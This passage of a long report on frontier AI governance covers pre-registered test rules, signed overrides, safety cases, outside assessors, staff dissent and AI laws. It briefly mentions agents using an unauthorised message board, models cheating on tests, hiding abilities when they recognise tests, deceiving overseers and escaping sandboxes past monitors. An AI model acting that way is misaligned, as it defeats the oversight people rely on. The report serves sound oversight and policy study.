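OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts also puts the burden on those who want to continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. Someone under pressure could still call an alert false just before the 30 minutes are up. Under OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, training should pause automatically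 if no one acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report.

A default also needs a system that can carry it out. By November OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The system might not have prevented the two-hour delay that California alleges in the September incident, because the human reviewers were slow to intervene.

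### Scoring and re-testing rules

A developer can also decide in advance how it will score a test and when it may rerun it. The plan would specify the tests, the grader, the elicitation effort, the number of runs and how to combine conflicting results. It would also have to specify how to score cheating attempts, since that choice alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from about 11 hours to over 270. Finally, it would list the faults that void a result, such as a grader that rejects correct answers.

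The most important clause in the plan covers what the developer does when someone finds a fault in a grader. Re-marking only the flagged results is selective scrutiny, even if the fault is real. A better rule requires the developer to re-mark every result from that grader, including the passes. The developer may re-run a test only if the plan also allows re-runs after clean results, and it must report every run.

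Without a plan fixed in advance, a developer with several tests can decide which one matters after seeing the results. Suppose five independent tests each flag 70% of dangerous models. A dangerous model then has an 83% chance of passing at least one, and the developer can usually find a respectable reason to prefer that test.

Medical researchers face the same temptation when a trial measures many outcomes and only one improves. Trial registration requires them to state, before they have results, which outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large heart trials from before and after this requirement and found far fewer positive results in the later trials. One would expect this change if researchers had previously been choosing favourable outcomes after seeing the results.

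The comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, though. The later trials may have tested less promising treatments, or ordinary care may have improved, leaving new treatments less room to help. The comparison also concerns only what researchers reported, and a developer could report an unwelcome result accurately and still release the model.

Anyone can compare a published trial with its entry in a public registry, but a developer can quietly rewrite an internal test plan that nobody outside has seen. It can also run the tests informally on an early version of the model, then write the plan once it knows which scoring rule is favourable. To prevent both, it would have to file the plan before anyone tests any version and keep a copy that the product team can't change.

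### Overrides on the record

No plan covers everything, so a developer needs a way to depart from its rules openly. An override record states the result, what the rule required, what the developer did instead and why, and the person who made the decision signs it. A useful record would also state what later evidence would show that the decision was wrong, because a vague reason is easy to reinterpret afterwards.

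Requiring a signature to continue is meant for cases where work goes on but nobody seems to have decided that it should. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using an unauthorised message board and advised that the test did not need to stop. If continuing had required a signature, someone would have had to decide whether they had the authority to sign, and might have asked what other teams had seen. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' policies often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

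A team is most likely to evade the requirement to record an override by calling the override something else, such as a reinterpretation, a false positive or a "holistic judgment". The requirement should therefore depend on what the company did. If the rule required a pause and the company did not pause, someone should have to sign a record, whatever the team calls the decision.

A record may not improve the decision, given how politicians responded when they had to justify themselves. It is useful mainly because it makes a named person answerable and lets the company count its overrides later.

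Under OpenAI's September guidelines, staff write down their dissents before a run as "pre-mortems", accounts of how it might go wrong, according to Mowshowitz's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This records objections while they can still affect the decision. IT之家 reports that a senior research leader's handling of the safety argument and of any incident also counts towards performance reviews under the guidelines. That could encourage care, or it could discourage leaders from classing an event as an incident. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep transcripts of agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite. Records of overrides would benefit from the same protection.

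### Penalties that rise with the errors

Bank regulators count how many days in 250 trading days, about a year, a bank's losses exceed its reported value at risk. As the count rises, they automatically raise the bank's capital charge through a series of bands. They don't have to prove that the bank cheated or find the fault in its model.

An accurate model at 99% confidence should have 2.5 overshoots in 250 days. If the days are independent, the chances of reaching higher counts are as follows:

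| True chance of an overshoot each day | Average in 250 days | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 5 | 56% | 3% |
| 4% | 10 | 97% | 54% |

Five overshoots, the point at which closer scrutiny begins, are weak evidence that a model is inaccurate. About one accurate model in nine would reach that number in a year by chance, and a model that overshoots twice as often as it should would stay below it 44% of the time. Ten are much stronger evidence, since an accurate model would produce them about once in 4,000 years. Bands are useful because they let the regulator impose a small charge on weak evidence and a larger one as the evidence grows, without having to decide on a single day whether the model is good or bad.

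Begley and colleagues found that overshoots jumped once a bank had passed five, which suggests that the threat of a penalty restrains banks, but less so after they have incurred it. Banks that were short of capital also under-reported their risk despite the count. Automatic penalties evidently reduce the problem without removing it.

AI developers could count errors in their own forecasts, since they have no daily record of catastrophes to count. Before each test, the safety team would write down a range that it is 95% sure will contain the score. In 20 independent forecasts, it should be wrong about once. If the forecasts are as good as the team claims, the chance of being wrong four or more times is less than 2%, so four errors could automatically widen the safety margin for later models. The developer could still evade this rule by making its ranges uselessly wide, but outsiders would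 notice if it published them.

### Safety cases before the next stage

The remaining rule requires an argument instead of a score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. If a developer can't make that argument, the model stays at its current stage.

Suppose a developer wants to continue a training run. In its safety case, it might argue that the run won't harm anyone outside the company because the model can't leave its sandbox, monitors would detect an escape in time to stop it, and the model is unlikely to try to escape. Tests support each claim. If a red team then escapes from the sandbox, the developer can't restore the safety case just by discrediting the red team's methods, as it could with an ordinary alarm, because it would still need evidence that the sandbox works.

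Combining the three protections helps less if the same cause can defeat all of them. If each fails 10% of the time and they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If a model recognises tests and hides its abilities, and this defeats all three, the rate could be close to one in ten. A developer that loses one protection can always argue that the others are enough, but it may be wrong about how independent they are.

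OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them harder to write rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power.

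Several senior managers, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. This is stricter than the 2025 framework, which lets leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. But everyone with a veto would be a senior manager at the same company. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wants a model's attempt to do something forbidden to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, since otherwise the record would make the model look better behaved than it is. He doubts the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but considers it far better than current practice.

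The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. The safety reviews that OpenAI now requires before internal use and before release fill part of this gap. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. As the model gains access to more systems, the safety case has to depend more on its alignment. The company also evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, so the safety case becomes weaker if the model stops revealing its intentions.

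OpenAI says that these requirements slow its releases, which would mean they have some force, but nobody outside the company can tell which releases they delayed. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and has since left OpenAI, thinks that rules alone won't be enough. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* summarises his argument that laboratories need the slow, redundant planning of nuclear power plants, and that the industry's culture works against it. In a company that assumes every run will happen, employees who write a safety case are likely to argue for going ahead, though a written requirement still gives a cautious employee something to cite.

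### Escape clauses

A policy can contain all of these rules and still include a clause that cancels them. Under Anthropic's first scaling policy, when a model triggered a threshold, the company would ask whether the test had been too conservative. This question is reasonable for a test with a safety margin, which is meant to trigger early and will sometimes trigger for a harmless model. But the company would ask it only after an unwelcome result. To treat both results equally, the policy would also have needed to require the company to ask after every pass whether the test had been too lenient.

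In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, it loses its influence and the world may be no safer. This may be true, but the change makes a pause depend on a judgement about rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders can't check. It also removes the pause when competition is closest and a company is most tempted to cut corners. Even without the pledge, Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incident.

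*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and find that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available, withholding it from one more model prevents little harm.

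The public announcement makes this an open override, which is better than a quiet one. However, the requirement to stay more protective ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful serious competitor. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Two dangerous models may also do more harm than one, for example if they fail in different ways or reach different users.

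The clause in xAI's policy is broader, allowing the company to decide that a model's benefits outweigh the risk indicated by a benchmark. In principle this is correct, because delay deprives users of those benefits, and a large enough benefit should raise the level of risk at which a model is held back. But METR notes that xAI relies more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most developers do, and a precise number means little if the company can override it with an estimate of benefits made after the test. If xAI wrote down the expected benefits before the test, it could still use the clause legitimately and would be much less tempted to inflate the benefits to justify a release. The policy also describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that xAI "may utilize", so it is unclear how firmly they bind the company.

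### A limit for every developer

Two of these clauses exist because a cautious company may lose ground to a careless one. To remedy this, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They cited the September pause in training and evaluation, which lasted 11 days and had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had paused without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

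Under the proposal, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th piece of a text before seeing it, and the text has *N* pieces, then:

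perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Perplexity suits a rule fixed in advance because it changes smoothly as models improve and needs no human grader, which leaves less to argue about afterwards.

Perplexity also has serious limits. Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the permitted perplexity range while its model became much more capable. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Other evaluations would have to supplement perplexity, which again raises the question of how to combine the measures.

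Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki's proposal does not yet include an initial limit or a starting date. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman expect the shared criteria to require some judgement. If each company judges its own models, a common limit will have many of the same loopholes as a private one.

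### Rules that rest on bad metrics

The main objection to these rules is that they tie decisions to measurements known to be weak. A fixed rule would have required developers to keep treating SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability after OpenAI's audit found flawed tests. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy on the grounds that they allow flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing.

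The usual reply is that a developer may change a rule for future models but not for the one awaiting a decision. A developer is less likely to know whom a change will help if the models it covers don't yet exist. Under this principle, JPMorgan's traders would have had to bring their portfolio back under the limit, as measured by the old risk model, before the bank applied the new one. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to release, so the principle would have limited any looser wording to Astra's successors.

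Developers can tighten a rule immediately, because people mainly suspect self-interest when a change lets a model through. They should also publish what they changed and why. Stelling and colleagues argue that without change logs, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. When OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its framework in 2025, it explained that it would track only risks that met five criteria, such as being measurable and severe, and would handle persuasion through other policies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that she was concerned about companies giving risks less priority just as their models came close to posing them. OpenAI's explanation would have been more convincing if it had been published well before any model reached that point.

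The reply is too strict when a test is plainly broken, because it would hold back a harmless model over a meaningless result. A developer can deal with this by separating the test from the threshold. It may repair a faulty grader for the pending model if it re-marks every affected result, but it may not move the threshold. Until the repair is finished, the result is void and therefore inconclusive, and under the burden-of-proof rule the model keeps its extra safeguards. The developer then has to wait for the repair, perhaps a few days for a grader and much longer for a saturated test with no replacement. If it can't wait, it can release the model through a signed override, in which someone has to explain why the delay would be worse than the risk.

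## Outside reviewers, internal dissent and legal duties

Even when an override is signed, the people who make it work for the company and rely on evidence the company produced. Outside reviewers can check that evidence, employees can object to how managers use it, and laws can require the company to disclose some of it. The effect of each check depends on who sees the raw results, who is allowed to publish them, and who can stop the decision.

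### OpenAI's four assessors

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named its first embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to non-public material. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them, Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models as they run. OpenAI offered "deep access" to its systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but each agreement covers a narrower area:

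| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods; employees whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
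| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a few models, at least one of them internal-only; the models' unedited reasoning; selected tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a published definition |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but it could also use this power to keep out a harsh critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing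 power and office space.

Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, which may be OpenAI's most capable. If it found that one of these models had deceived OpenAI's tests, the public report would omit this and could still show no problems.

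Apollo Research has different restrictions. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold material because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work is essential.

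That right is useful because a reader who knows that OpenAI refused to confirm four findings can discount a reassuring conclusion, even without knowing whether the four were serious. Apollo has already begun to explain its limits. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so.

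METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depends on an agreement about its scope. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. It may make models safer, but it gives outsiders less of a check on OpenAI's decisions than a report written for them would.

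### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so someone who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to use that route.

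Which employees an assessor interviews can matter as much as how many. Suppose five people in a department of 50 know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews ten people at random has a 69% chance of meeting at least one of them. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be zero, even if it picks its most senior staff in good faith. Apollo can suggest names, but this helps only if it already knows whom to suggest.

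Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the most relevant to how managers handle an unwelcome metric, because an assessor may find that a test is weak without learning whether managers ignored its result, or that a model misbehaved without learning who knew about it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

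Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for controlling the investigations and giving each assessor different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own descriptions of their terms support much of the magazine's account.

OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry had no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI promised more in September than it granted in November.

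Anthropic made a similar pledge and has come closer to fulfilling it, with one evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

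Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Even so, outsiders had to take much of METR's November assessment on trust because of its redactions.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Both companies choose their evaluators, so an evaluator may still worry, as the Hugging Face investigators did, that a harsh report will make the company less likely to invite it back.

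### The committee that can stop a release

None of these assessors can stop a model. At OpenAI, the outside body closest to having that power is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This arrangement could work even if the public never sees the findings, because the committee's members can act on them.

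The committee's power to require safeguards and halt a release comes partly from the agreements under which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from a coalition that opposed the restructuring, welcomes this evidence but notes that nobody has published when or why the committee intervened. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two delays followed unwelcome test results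 or incomplete paperwork.

The coalition also doubts that the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The committee can halt a release, but that power is of little use if members learn about a problem afterwards. The public does not know whether anyone told them about the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

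Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company they oversee. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board in September 2026. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, his appointment raised the number of directors who serve only the nonprofit from one to two out of 11.

### What METR could say about earlier models

Before these pilots, outside testers usually signed a confidentiality agreement and tested a model from their own offices. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public account. The communications team's role suggests that OpenAI may have been concerned about more than trade secrets.

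METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would review the evaluation for confidential information and would not change its conclusions. METR made no changes that it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

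OpenAI's right to block a conclusion makes a published reassurance weaker evidence, even if OpenAI never used that right. If METR had found that the model was too dangerous to release, it could have told readers only with OpenAI's approval or if it could support the finding from public information. METR disclosed the restriction, so readers can allow for it.

METR had a different role in 2025, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and train further. OpenAI could not withdraw the model after release, so it tried beforehand to find out how dangerous someone could make it. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks, including harmful ones, then checked whether it reached the High threshold.

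METR reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group received METR's 17 recommendations before the decision. OpenAI limited METR to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, so METR could propose improvements to the planned test but not a long laboratory study.

OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the rest. METR counted eight, including five of the six it had marked as highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had partly addressed the sixth. Readers can rarely see what happens to such advice, but here both organisations published their counts.

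Some of the changes were substantial. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. The test mattered because o3 had already outscored the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and re-ran it on every model, not only the one awaiting release.

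OpenAI did not fully adopt the recommendation most relevant when a result is unwelcome. METR asked for clear criteria for deciding whether a model had reached High. OpenAI first answered that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds". It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't check whether it fixed them before it saw the results. METR had also used a comparison with an unpublished draft to describe OpenAI's response to this recommendation, and OpenAI had METR remove the comparison.

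### Clinical trials: the sponsor does not see the results

Large clinical trials separate the people who see early results from the people who want the treatment to succeed. An independent data monitoring board regularly checks how many patients in each group have died or become ill. The company that pays for the trial and the doctors who treat the patients normally can't see these comparisons until the trial ends, so they can't look for a more favourable analysis of the early results.

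The board follows stopping limits that the trial's organisers set in advance. These have to allow for repeated checks. If a board tested a worthless drug five times at the usual 5% standard, it would find a false difference in about 14% of trials. A common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, demands very strong evidence early and relaxes the standard later. For the *k*th of five equally spaced checks, the limit is:

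*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

Here *z* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors. The limit is 4.56 at the first check, a difference that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials. It falls to 2.63 at the third check and 2.04 at the last. Across all five checks, the risk of a false finding stays at 5%. Boards often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because the two mistakes have different consequences.

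Safety monitoring can stop a very valuable product. In late November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib, a drug to raise "good" cholesterol, would be one of the most important of its generation. Two days later Pfizer ended the main trial, which had about 15,000 patients, because the monitoring board had found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 among the others. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap this large would occur about seven times in 1,000. Pfizer then abandoned the drug.

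The board's advice is not binding, but companies nearly always follow a recommendation to stop for safety, partly because regulators and ethics committees could later ask why they had not. The arrangement also benefits from conditions that AI evaluations lack: deaths are easy to count, the two groups differ only in their treatment, and thousands of patients take part.

An AI developer could still copy the separation by having an outside group hold the test questions and the grader, run the test, and apply the preset limit before the product team sees any score. OpenAI has not announced such an arrangement with any of its four assessors, who will examine evidence that OpenAI's staff have often already seen and interpreted.

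### Aducanumab: advisers without a veto

Advice that a decision-maker can ignore may still matter if it is public. A well-known recent example involves aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 2021.

Its manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because a planned analysis predicted that both would fail. After more results arrived from patients already in the trials, Biogen reported that a high dose had slowed decline by 22% in one trial but had not helped in the other. Biogen argued that the successful trial was the better guide because more of its patients had received the full dose for long enough.

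Biogen's explanation was possible, but the company formed it after seeing which trial had succeeded. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA's own statistical reviewer also found the evidence inadequate.

The agency approved the drug anyway, on a different basis. It accepted that aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of patients, and judged that this was reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that argument. In the terms used earlier for AI developers, the FDA changed the metric after the original one produced an unwelcome result. It did so openly, and the law allowed it to accept this kind of evidence for serious diseases.

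The agency's argument had some merit. Lecanemab, a related drug that also removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a trial reported after the decision. But that result doesn't show that aducanumab itself helped patients. More than a third of patients on the high dose of aducanumab had brain swelling, mostly without symptoms, so a wrong approval risked harming patients as well as wasting money.

The advisers could not stop the approval, but three of them resigned in protest, and the panel's public vote gave Medicare and others grounds to doubt the FDA's decision and act on that doubt. Medicare, the public insurer for most Americans with Alzheimer's disease, limited its coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Few people took the drug, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would withdraw it.

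OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also has no veto, but nobody outside the company sees its vote. If it advised against a release and the company went ahead, customers, insurers and regulators would not know to be careful unless OpenAI told them or an employee leaked the advice.

### Formal dissent at NASA

Employees often know about a weak test or a neglected warning before any outsider does. In January 2003 foam insulation broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as engineers had before the *Challenger* launch.

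NASA afterwards gave engineers a formal way to dissent. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, record the disagreement while supporting the decision, or ask for a higher-level review. In a review, both sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, then their differing positions and recommendations. A more senior manager decides and tells the dissenter why. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal as far as the head of NASA. Engineering and safety specialists also have a line of authority separate from that of the managers responsible for the schedule.

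The joint statement of facts is the most useful part of the procedure when a dispute is about a measurement. If both sides first agree on what a test found and how often it is wrong, a manager can't easily present a disagreement about acceptable risk as a fault in the test. The procedure also makes it less likely that people will treat the dissenter's silence as consent.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety used their right to object and recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that foam damage would threaten the shuttle more than its crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station, and that further delay would create pressure on later flights. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the station.

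*Discovery*'s safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but he did override the objections openly. He stated the risk he accepted, why he accepted it and who had disagreed. Although a procedure like this can't stop a determined leader, it prevents the leader from claiming later that nobody objected.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early autumn 2026. All three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. The researchers and OpenAI give different reasons for the dismissals.

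Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking, and he believed these warnings were the real reason for his dismissal. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

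OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. OpenAI denied ever dismissing them or anyone else for raising safety concerns. It declined to give details, saying it normally keeps employment matters private.

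Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. A researcher can raise a serious concern and also break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the messages to METR, the policy they allegedly broke, and a record of how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

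The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe they can safely do than on OpenAI's motive. In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. An employee who doesn't know which message led to Korbak's dismissal may decide not to send any. OpenAI could reduce this fear, without discussing the case, by publishing rules on what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

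The dispute also affects how much the embedded assessments can find. All three researchers regard OpenAI's November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. In the week Balesni left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after that promise. Balesni is not a neutral witness, but the terms that Transluce and Apollo later published are consistent with his account.

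### What the law requires

A legal duty can give employees and outsiders rights that don't depend on a company's goodwill. The main laws differ in what they require once someone contests an evaluation:

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risk assessments and serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
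| Illinois, Whistleblower Act as amended | 1 January 2025 | Do not punish workers who report serious dangers | Back pay, damages and civil penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| European Union, AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | For developers of these models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

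California's law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment before they release a new frontier model, and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare what a company published with what it knew.

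The law mainly makes a developer follow its own framework. It does not decide who is right about a contested test or set a level of risk at which the developer must stop. Being held to their own frameworks gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has done so, because its Frontier Governance Framework is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, whereas the newer one says that it "may solicit and obtain input". A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

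SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Private evaluators such as METR are not among the listed recipients, so the law might not protect a researcher who took a concern to one of them without permission. This gap matters more as developers rely more on private evaluators.

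Illinois's amended act covers a wider group of workers and is not specific to AI. It protects a worker who reports, in good faith, a practice that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Both a software tester and a specialist in catastrophic risk could use it. The act does not require evaluations, and a worker who reports a doubtful test result would still have to show a good-faith belief that the danger was substantial.

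New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule that would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped the ban and moved closer to California's. Under the ban, a court could have asked whether a company had treated the evidence reasonably, not only whether it had followed its own rules. But judges would also have had to settle disputes that experts can't, as Japanese courts had to over TEPCO's tsunami estimate.

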